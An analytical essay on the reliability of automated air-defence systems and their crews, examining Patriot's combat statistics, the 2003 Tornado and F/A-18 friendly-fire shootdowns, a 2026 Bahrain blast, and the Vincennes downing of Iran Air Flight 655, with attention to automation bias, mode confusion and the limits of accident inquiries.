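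The 2007 version fits the other evidence better. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of real ballistic missiles, eight of them successes and one a probable success. Adding the two aircraft gives 11. The later wording may reflect how the system classified its targets, since it had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. But it had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the phrase would still cover only ten engagements.

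The fraction combines interception with target identification. The interceptors destroyed nine of nine missiles, or eight and probably a ninth, while targets were misidentified in two of 11 engagements. The U.S. Army's December 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, gives the result as "nine of nine" and reports the friendly-fire deaths separately.

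Even the nine-of-nine record depends on which missiles are counted. *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003) describes an objection by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group. She started with the 23 Iraqi launches that the Army had documented and subtracted the nine intercepts, one missile that blew itself up and four others. Counting the remaining nine as failures would halve the success rate. But the Defense Science Board found that Patriot had engaged every missile that threatened an area it was assigned to defend. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson, who explained that batteries had let six missiles go because of where they were going to land. The system should hold fire when a missile is bound for empty desert. Samson's objection therefore holds only for missiles that were heading for something Patriot had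 to protect, and the launch total alone does not show which ones were.

The shootdown rate depends just as much on the denominator. Coalition forces flew 41,000 sorties, so the shootdowns come to roughly one friendly aircraft per 20,500. A pilot wondering about the risk of a flight needs a figure like that, but a commander deciding whether to trust the next engagement needs one closer to the 18%. Neither number is the software's error rate, because the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

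### How little such numbers teach

Patriot hit friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements. If every engagement carried the same chance of such a failure, independently of the others, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from roughly 2% to 52%. The record is therefore compatible both with a good system that had bad luck and with one whose engagements were as likely as not to be mistakes.

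A clean record would have proved little more. If the true failure rate were 24%, a run of 11 engagements without a failure would still happen about once in 20 times:

(1 − 0.24)^11 ≈ 0.05

By the same reasoning, the nine intercepts out of nine are consistent with an interceptor that fails up to about 28% of the time. To show with the same confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, the Army would need about 300 consecutive engagements without a failure.

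The assumption of independence is also doubtful. The two shootdowns happened in the same war, with the same software and similar training, so a shared weakness could have contributed to both. The 11 engagements therefore provide less information than 11 independent trials would, and they provide little evidence about the next war, in which the software, the enemy and the air traffic will all be different.

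Flight tests do not fill the gap. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation, listed four developmental Patriot flight tests by the Army in fiscal year 2013 and a Missile Defense Agency test in which Patriot destroyed a cruise missile and engaged a ballistic missile. At that pace it would take decades to collect 300 intercepts. Test ranges also rarely reproduce the conditions in which identification fails. DOT&E noted in its 2005 assessment that testing a Patriot battalion against realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft, required simulators. It also recorded a live test in which the battery detected and tracked its target correctly but the interceptor failed.

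### Combat up to 2026

Patriot has seen much more combat since, in Ukraine from 2023 and in the Gulf in 2026. Most of the counts of missiles shot down come from governments at war. Calculating a success rate from those counts would require wreckage searches and independent sensors, which the Army mostly lacked in 1991. Calculating how often Patriot misidentifies what it tracks would also require a count of the wrong labels that did not lead to a shot.

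An explosion in Bahrain shows how hard it is to establish what happened in even one engagement. Before dawn on 9 March 2026, ten days into the American war with Iran, a blast over the Mahazza neighbourhood injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that an interceptor from an American-operated Patriot battery had passed over the neighbourhood. They thought the interceptor's explosion had caused most of the damage.

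Their main evidence is a video shot near the battery, which shows an interceptor leaving on a low path instead of climbing like the one before it. They used the height of the buildings in the picture to calculate that the interceptor was about 240 metres above sea level when it disappeared from view. A flash followed 1.3 seconds later. The damage was spread over several streets with no crater, as would be expected from a mid-air explosion, and fragments had struck a house about 120 metres further along the missile's path. They attributed the battery to the United States because it had been on the site since at least 2009, and Bahrain had no Patriots before 2024.

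US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said on the day of the blast that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood, and it called reports of a failed Patriot a lie. Reuters' *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Bahrain acknowledged on 21 March that a Patriot had been involved, but maintained that it had intercepted an Iranian drone and had not malfunctioned. Bahrain would not say whose missile it was, and a senior US official did not answer specific questions. Neither government had produced evidence of a drone by 22 March, when Reuters published its report. Three outside specialists who read the analysis for Reuters found no reason to dispute it.

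Lewis and colleagues considered four explanations, which imply different failures:

- The battery fired two interceptors at a real target and one of them malfunctioned. They thought this most likely, and it would be an interceptor failure.
- The interceptor hit a low-flying drone and both exploded above the houses, as Bahrain maintains. Identification and interceptor would both have worked, and the fault would lie in the decision to fire so low over a residential area.
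- The battery fired at a false radar return, which would be a failure of identification.
- The interceptor missed a drone, which then exploded over the neighbourhood by itself. They thought this would need too many coincidences.

The evidence that a Patriot was there is strong, and Bahrain no longer denies it. The case against a drone is weaker because it rests partly on the absence of drone debris. Reuters could not find pictures of fragments from either a drone or a missile, and Bahrain had been arresting people for posting videos of attacks. The footage does not show which engagement mode the battery was in or what its operators saw, so the explosion cannot yet be used as evidence about human oversight.

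Three American F-15E fighters had been lost over Kuwait a week earlier, but on present evidence they should not be counted in Patriot's record. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon and announced an investigation. All six crew members survived. Jennings's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait identified the unit that fired, and that other early reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter aircraft.

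The public record for Aegis is thinner. Navy ships in the Red Sea faced dozens of drones and missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen after October 2023. On 30 January 2024, one missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's last-resort gun destroyed it (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*). This would count as a success in a tally of intercepts, but the ship may have detected the missile late, a longer-range interceptor may have missed, or the crew may have held its fire. The official who confirmed the event would not explain why the gun had been necessary. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet, and investigators found faults in the ship's identification equipment.

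### What a crew finds out

Crews learn about uptime more directly than about the other two kinds of reliability, because a radar that shuts down or a launcher that does not respond is obvious to the people who have to repair it. The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot battalions operated reliably in 2003, so this feedback was reassuring. But reliable operation does not show whether the software can tell an aircraft from a missile.

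Crews rarely get feedback on how well their interceptors work, and in 1991 the feedback was misleading. In 2003 other sensors confirmed most of the intercepts, but few crews had made an intercept they could learn from. The United States deployed up to 40 batteries and carried out 11 engagements, so if one battery handled each engagement, at least 29 never fired. Their crews had to rely on other people for what they knew about the interceptor.

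Crews get the least feedback on how well the system identifies aircraft. If the software labels a friendly airliner "unknown" or "hostile" and nobody fires, the crew never learns that the label was wrong unless an operator questions it at the time or someone later compares it with flight records. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from 1991 that Patriot, in automatic mode, nearly fired on friendly aircraft. None of these incidents led to a shootdown, and he recalls that the Army came out of the war complacent about the system.

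The Army had better information than its crews. Boese reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise, and that another in April 2002 produced simulated engagements of friendly forces. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises before it did so in the war. Hawley's 2007 study adds that a series of operational tests had exposed the software's tendency to misclassify tracks, but that this knowledge was never incorporated into operator training or procedures.

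Simulator training can supply some of the missing feedback, because the instructors know what every track really is and can tell the crew at once when it has accepted a wrong label. But the instructors also decide how many wrong labels to include, so a crew can practise catching errors without learning how often the real system makes them.

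## Investigations of the Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003

Twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired on allied aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three aviators. British and American investigators then established what the crews had seen and how long they had to decide. Investigators do not reconstruct these details for crews that never fire.

The Army had sent Patriot to the region to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, the system had no assigned role against aircraft, and its only other task was to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, so some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the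 air had "atrophied".

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (still 22 March in London), a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the crew of a nearby Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and they fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

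The software had applied its criteria correctly, but those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and a jet starting its descent met them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and reflected the known threat from Iraq. Few operators could have spotted the problem. In *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an information paper for the Army's air-defence school, Douglas (2003) reported that soldiers generally knew very little about the tables of settings they loaded at start-up, or how those settings affected an air battle.

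A valid reply in Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode, would have prevented the engagement. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft had logged no fault. But the investigators found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. They thought its IFF power supply had probably failed, and learned that some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but aircrew could use it only if they knew their IFF was not working.

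The battery could also have recognised a reply in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. The investigators counted this as a contributory factor. If they were right about the power supply, the missing codes matter less, because a transponder without power would probably have been silent in both modes.

While the battery waited for its communications equipment, the crew could reach the battalion only through a radio relay to a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links. The published summary does not record whether the crew tried to use the relay in the minute they had.

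The Register (2004) quoted a description of "inexperienced US troops", while the Ministry of Defence described the Patriot crew as fully trained. Both could be true, since the training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and had not focused on identifying false alarms. Hawley (2007) also criticised the Army's habit of putting inexperienced people in key crew positions.

The British investigators were more certain about some contributory factors than others, but they did not rank them. The last column of the table is inferred from their summary and Douglas's paper.

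| Factor | Effect, according to the investigators | Could the crew have known? |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado did not reply in Mode 4 | A reply would have prevented the engagement | No, a missile would have been silent too |
| The crew fired early | The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited | Only if someone had taught them that this could happen |
| The crew lacked the wider air picture | With it, they would have been more likely to recognise a friend | They knew that the link was missing, but not what it would have shown |
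| Nobody had loaded Mode 1 codes | The accident became more likely | Probably |
| The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | A descending jet could meet them | Unlikely |

Waiting was the only remedy the crew fully controlled, but the investigators found that the Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting was also dangerous, because if the missile had been real, it would have been heading for the crew's own radar.

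US Central Command (CENTCOM) blamed the Tornado's transponder, found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement, and disciplined nobody (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the RAF's findings to Parliament, maintained that there was no single cause. The British account is more convincing, because a failed transponder explains why the battery could not identify the Tornado as friendly but not why the software mistook the jet for a missile.

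### The F/A-18

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events that CENTCOM published. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its battalion's command centre, which marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Operators in all three places became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same missile. The battery near the front then launched two interceptors.

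Riggs (2004), a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion, gives more detail in *Blue On Blue*. His account of the night itself relies on unnamed sources, so it is weaker evidence than the official summary. He reports that the screen at Echo Battery showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position. Several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile, which looked nothing like the false tracks the crew had seen before.

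CENTCOM concluded that the operators had mistaken White's jet for a missile. In Hawley's account, however, there was a false track that matched no real object. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The interceptor flew where the software sent it, turned on its own seeker, and found White's jet rather than a ballistic missile.

A hypothesis by the physicist Theodore Postol might reconcile the two accounts. In Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, two similar radars follow one aircraft in the same operating mode. A radar works out distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so if it picks up an echo of the other radar's pulse, it gets the distance wrong. The error is

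dL / 2, where dL = c·dt + dR

Here c is the speed of light, dt is the time difference between the two radars' pulses, and dR is the difference in the distance the pulses travel. A timing difference of 100 microseconds puts a "ghost" 15 kilometres from the aircraft. If the timing difference drifts, the ghost moves at a speed largely unrelated to the aircraft's. Such a ghost would be a false track, as in Hawley's account, but it would exist only because a real jet was there.

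Postol called this a guess, and the published official findings do not confirm it. But stray signals were a known problem. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* cites an Army official who admitted in 1992 that electronic noise from American equipment had caused Patriots to fire at phantom targets in the Gulf War.

How to judge the crew depends partly on whether the track was a mislabelled jet or a ghost. An operator could press a tab to see a track's speed, which would have exposed a mislabelled jet but not a ghost moving at a missile's speed. Riggs's sources described a similar case that night which ended well. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's pair changed from "unknown" to a ballistic missile on Alpha Battery's screen. The officers there had an order to launch, but they had more time and held fire while they examined the flight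 data.

### How the standby safeguard failed

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries leave the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready status.

When the missile track appeared on 2 April, the tactical director, the officer in charge of the battalion's cabin, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director wanted only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles and the software already had a target, so the system fired as soon as a launcher became available. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

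According to The Washington Post's paraphrase, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news story that NBC News Clone republished, quotes the CENTCOM summary directly. In that wording, which is closer to Hawley's version, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two missiles were launched. CENTCOM also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain how. According to the same summary, the staff had to launch quickly, so the director may have been about to order a shot anyway.

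The safeguard had a basic flaw, because commanders had made the order to bring a launcher to ready the last human decision, and officers thought of that order as preparation. In semi-automatic mode, it only makes a shot possible, and someone still has to fire. In automatic mode, it causes the shot if an eligible target is in the queue. Officers would also want to give the order as soon as a missile appeared, which is when the second look was supposed to happen. The director gave the order from the battalion's cabin, but the mode that determined its effect was set at the batteries.

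Hawley later judged standby a poor way to prevent automatic engagements. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he describes its replacement, a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, reacted more drastically. After White's death it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved the specific engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for such approval. Commanders had in effect gone from relying heavily on the system to barely using it, and they were lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

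### Who or what fired at the Tornado

Sources disagree about the engagement mode in the Tornado case. Breaking Defense reported that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time. FlightGlobal (2004) wrote that the battery was in "autonomous mode" and linked this to the missing communications equipment. The Ministry of Defence used "autonomous" for a battery working apart from its battalion. The term therefore describes the battery's isolation, not whether the crew or the system could fire.

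According to the British summary, the crew launched the missile, had a minute to decide and could have delayed firing. This suggests a human decision, which best fits semi-automatic mode, though a crew in automatic mode also decides, in a sense, when it lets a countdown run out. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" but did not say which mode was in use in either shootdown.

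Hawley writes that the batteries in the F/A-18 case were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that by 2003 crews could set automatic fire for ballistic missiles alone. A battery could then have fired automatically at a ballistic missile but still needed a soldier to authorise a shot at an anti-radiation missile. If so, a person fired at the Tornado and the computer fired at the F/A-18. This is the best reading of the public evidence, but no public official document confirms it.

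### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board listed three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot. In the third, on 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 thought an enemy missile system was targeting him and fired at a Patriot battery, damaging its radar but injuring nobody. Because the mistake was the pilot's, the incident has no bearing on how far Patriot crews trusted their own system.

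The Board found three shortfalls in the shootdowns. Mode 4 worked very poorly. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks as planners tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were a poor match for the war.

The Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software and let it run mostly automatically, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. The Board explained that this did not match conditions in Iraq, where almost everything in the air was friendly. Coalition aircraft had flown more than 4,000 sorties for each of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged. The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions and changing the software, displays and training to match.

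The public version of the report does not describe the display faults, but the console's basic design suggests one. MIT Technology Review described a control station that shows the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon looks the same whether the track met the criteria easily or barely, unless the operator calls up more data.

### Does automation bias explain the shootdowns?

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootdowns. According to Hawley's 2007 study, Vane was already worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation". Hawley's team read the reports of the boards of inquiry, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train. The team concluded that the crews had shown automation bias, but traced this to decisions that designers, trainers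 and commanders had made years earlier.

Vane wanted an explanation of how the Army's air-defence branch had got into this position, rather than another analysis of the incidents. Hawley describes the team's causal model as broad and conceptual. The model is good evidence about the culture the crews came from, but whether either crew showed automation bias in its shootdown is a separate question. A crew showed automation bias only if it had evidence against the system's label for the aircraft and enough time to use that evidence, but failed to do so.

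The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little independent evidence for checking the system's label. Their IFF query got no reply, which agreed with the label, but the software had already counted the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The battalion had better evidence, and more would have appeared on the crew's screen had they waited. They could be faulted for not waiting, but a crew that had learned to engage early and had never heard of automation bias would have done the same. The diagnosis of automation bias therefore applies more to the Army's training than to these soldiers.

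There was more reason for doubt in the F/A-18 case. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes Riggs's report that ghost tracks had appeared on Patriot screens hundreds of times before and during the invasion. He was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when the crew saw what looked like an incoming missile and a Raytheon contractor burst in, shouting at them not to shoot. Soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. After a neighbouring battery destroyed its first Iraqi missile, a soldier admitted that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real.

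"Absolute trust" describes these crews poorly, because they knew that the system produced false missiles. But they had no reliable way to recognise one, and the Raytheon trainer could not reproduce these ghosts for practice. A battery in Jordan had met the problem before the invasion, but Riggs and Douglas both reported that the Army did not pass its experience to units in Kuwait. Crews therefore had to learn from the ghosts they happened to see, and the track on 2 April looked different. They distrusted a specific kind of track, as good calibration requires, but relied on the wrong cue to identify it.

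Agreement between the batteries made matters worse. Suppose that before any report the odds of a real missile are 1 to 100, and that a battery is 20 times as likely to report a missile when one is there as when none is. One report raises the odds to 20 to 100, a probability of 17%. Two independent reports raise them to 400 to 100, or 80%. But if the same interference affects both radars, the second report adds nothing and the probability stays at 17%. These illustrative numbers show how operators who did not know that the two reports shared a cause could reason sensibly from them and still be far too confident.

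The crew's expectations came from intelligence as well as from the machine. Riggs was present when intelligence officers predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala. Soldiers who expect a missile will readily believe a report of one from either a computer or a colleague.

By Riggs's account, the order to ready the launchers came seconds before the predicted impact, and the interceptors launched before anyone could check the target's speed. Alpha Battery, which had the same training but more time, did check the speed. This comparison favours time pressure over blind trust as the explanation, although Alpha also differed in not being the apparent target.

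Mode confusion, in which a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another, better explains the launch itself. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, uses a method that treats accidents as failures of control, many of which happen when a controller's mental model of a process no longer matches the process. McCarthy applied the method only to the Tornado shootdown, where it highlighted the battery's dependence on a single source of identification. The method fits the F/A-18 shootdown even better, because the director thought he could still decide whether to fire, while the system was set up to treat the command he had just given as that decision.

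Mode confusion explains why the system fired without a deliberate order, but not why three groups of operators believed the track was a missile. If the launchers had stayed on standby for another 20 seconds, someone might have checked the track's speed, or the director might have ordered the shot deliberately.

### The reprimand

Hawley reports that an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board found that there was enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. In his view, the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

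CENTCOM's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The two statements could both be true if the Army board recommended a reprimand and senior officers rejected it, but neither source confirms this. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished.

Hawley has a strong case on the narrow point. White's father said that the interceptors destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time the director would have had to realise that missiles had launched, perhaps without his intending it, conclude that the target was false, and have the missiles destroyed in flight. If he was wrong, a missile would hit Echo Battery. It is hard to see what evidence could have justified that decision so quickly, especially since Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18.

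His objection does not apply to the order given before the launch. An officer can know what "ready" does in automatic mode before any track appears, so criticism of that order does not depend on knowing the outcome. It may still be fairer to criticise whoever introduced the standby procedure without making sure that directors understood it.

The same charge applies, less strongly, to Hawley's own account. He calls the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen", which is easy to say in hindsight. But he had set out the risks in a 1992 working paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything. Still, he had warned only in general terms that crews would over-rely on automation, which is not the same as predicting a confused order about launchers. He also had an interest in seeing his warning confirmed.

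### What an accident inquiry can show about trust

Investigators can establish the equipment's settings, the order of events, the time available and what the Army had taught. These facts are often enough to tell whether a crew had a real chance to catch the error. Whether the crew trusted the system is harder to establish, because a crew can fire without trusting it, and operators' memories of what they believed may change once they know what they hit.

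The records of 2003 were also poor. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. Riggs reported that none of the electronic data recorders were working in the battalion that shot down White. The full American reports remain classified, so outsiders see short summaries and quotations chosen by other people. McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado shootdown, for example, relies on the same published British findings, so it can reinterpret the crew's decision but adds no new evidence about what they were thinking.

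The most serious limit of the inquiries is that they start from failures. They leave out the errors that crews caught, so they cannot show what share of errors crews catch. If "hundreds" of false tracks means at least 200, and only the one on 2 April led to a launch, then more than 99% did not. That figure overstates the crews' performance, because many of the tracks appeared before the war or may have threatened nothing that a battery had to defend, and the system would not have fired at them anyway. But it would be just as misleading to conclude from the two shootdowns alone that crews caught no errors.

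According to Riggs's sources, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once on the day after White's death. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had the authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held fire. The sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. The crew had the same equipment and training as the night before, when it had fired on a convincing track.

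## Investigations of two Aegis shootdowns, 1988 and 2024

The Patriot crews of 2003 fired at aircraft that their system had mislabelled, and they had little means of checking the labels. Aegis cruisers have larger teams and more instruments, but their crews have also fired on the wrong aircraft. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although its radar was tracking the aircraft accurately. USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in 2024, and narrowly missed another, while parts of its identification equipment were failing. In both cases investigators treated the shots as the captain's decision, not as automatic engagements.

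### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The flight was 27 minutes late, and Iran's air force used the same airport. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

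CENTCOM appointed Rear Admiral William Fogarty to investigate. The ship's computers had taped the radar tracks, the IFF replies and most operators' button presses, so he could compare the tapes with what the crew remembered. The table is based on Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | Distance | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
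|---|---|---|---|
| 6.47 | 47 | 900 feet; IFF code 6760 in Mode 3 | Labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6.50 | 34 | 6,160 feet; Mode 3 only | Reported a military Mode 2 code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 6.51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away |
| 6.52 | 20 | 10,000 feet | Kept sending warnings; the captain held fire |
| 6.53 | 16 | 11,230 feet, 371 knots | Soon began to report a falling altitude |
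| 6.54:05 | about 12 | Over 12,000 feet, 380 knots | The captain turned the firing key |
| 6.54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, had known about the track for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds when he turned the firing key, and he had spent most of that time directing the gun battle. One gun jammed at 6.50. Keeping the other pointed at the boats required such a hard turn at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles in the combat information center.

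Rogers had put an officer he trusted highly beside him to follow the air picture and advise him. A less experienced officer took over as the ship's air warfare coordinator, the person who would normally have checked the operators' reports. The tapes suggest that he struggled with his console. Aegis kept prompting him to select a weapon, and he pressed the wrong button five times before finding the one for the Standard Missile. General George Crist, the head of CENTCOM, reviewed the investigation and concluded that the change of officers had removed a second check on what Rogers heard.

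### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

The F-14 identification probably came from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The sailor who supervised identification could send IFF queries from a separate indicator, which picked up replies only from a band of distances that he set by hand. He selected Flight 655 as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the indicator was still set to the distance of Bandar Abbas. That morning's weather had also formed a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals unusually far. The military aircraft could therefore have answered a query meant for the airliner.

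The reply was code 1100 in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use, and American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor had attributed the reply to the wrong aircraft, though he could not establish which aircraft had sent it. Aegis also matched IFF replies to tracks automatically, and its records never showed a Mode 2 reply from Flight 655.

The F-14 report then spread without the evidence for it. Several people heard "F-14" over the internal voice circuit, and some believed it came from the ship's signals-intelligence room, whose operator denied saying it. Another operator typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screens, where nothing showed that the label rested on a single reading.

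A reassigned track number could also have misled the crew. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, while USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, numbered it 4131. The ships' computers matched both tracks to one aircraft and kept 4131. Three minutes later, a British warship's data link assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would have read the strike aircraft's speed and altitude instead of the airliner's.

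The tapes show that one operator did so, for five seconds. The distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 knots that two of the crew later remembered for the airliner. But it was above 11,000 feet, so it does not explain why they also remembered 7,800 feet. Fogarty ruled out a "crossover", in which the data link gives two aircraft the same number at the same time. Someone could still have read the wrong track, especially since the tapes did not capture what the captain and his air adviser called up. But one five-second look is weak evidence for an error that several people made.

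Rogers received correct altitude reports until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on updates about air tracks, began calling out that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he might have confused range with altitude, or might have called out only the decreasing range and been misunderstood to mean altitude.

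The displays made such a mistake hard to catch. The large screens that the captain and his advisers watched showed a track's position, course and speed, but could not show changes in its altitude. A small readout at each console gave the altitude as a number, without indicating whether it was rising or falling. To tell, an operator had to remember an earlier number and compare it with the current one.

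Some of the crew's memories of a descent may have come from after the missiles hit. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles, but the tapes show the airliner at that height 33 seconds after impact, when it was falling into the sea. This mistaken memory cannot explain why the crew reported a descent before the launch, but it shows how unreliable their recollections were. The Pentagon's first public account was also unreliable. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

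Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the testimony differed from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress who are convinced of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. The crew had reason to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April, and intelligence had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Fogarty added that the petty officer saw the new air warfare coordinator as weak and had begun to take the lead, even shouting his reports.

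The diagnosis is plausible but hard to test, because the specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and the main evidence for the distortion is the error it is meant to explain. The Sides offers a rough comparison. Its crew watched the same aircraft climb to about 11,000 feet, and two operators took it for a regular commercial flight. The captain judged that it was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship. But the Sides was not in a gun battle and, like the Patriot battery that checked a track's speed in 2003, did not appear to be the target.

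### What Aegis knew about the airliner

Fogarty found that Aegis recorded Flight 655's altitude, speed and IFF code correctly. His findings do not support the claim, made in some accounts, that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew overruled it. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", following a standing order to apply that label to every track that originated in Iran. The ship's rule for identifying some tracks automatically applied only to objects above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots. Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking.

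The correct IFF code would not have shown whether the aircraft was an airliner or a fighter. Every aircraft can reply in Mode 3, and American crews had seen Iranian military aircraft use it and fly along civil air routes. An officer who read the displays perfectly would have seen an aircraft climbing in a commercial corridor and transmitting a code that either type could send.

The senior officers disagreed about whether better information would have changed Captain Rogers's decision. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He considered it decisive that the aircraft came from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer warnings, while Rogers was already in a fight and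 had almost no time.

Crowe's argument gives too much weight to the aircraft's silence. The Vincennes sent more than half of its warnings on a military frequency that airliners did not use. In the others, it addressed an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by its position, course or speed, and Fogarty found that pilots could not be sure which aircraft the ship meant. He also thought the airliner's crew were probably too busy with the climb to listen to the emergency channel. An innocent aircraft was about as likely to stay silent as a hostile one. Altitude was better evidence, and Fogarty called it one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. A false report of a descent is therefore hard to dismiss as a detail.

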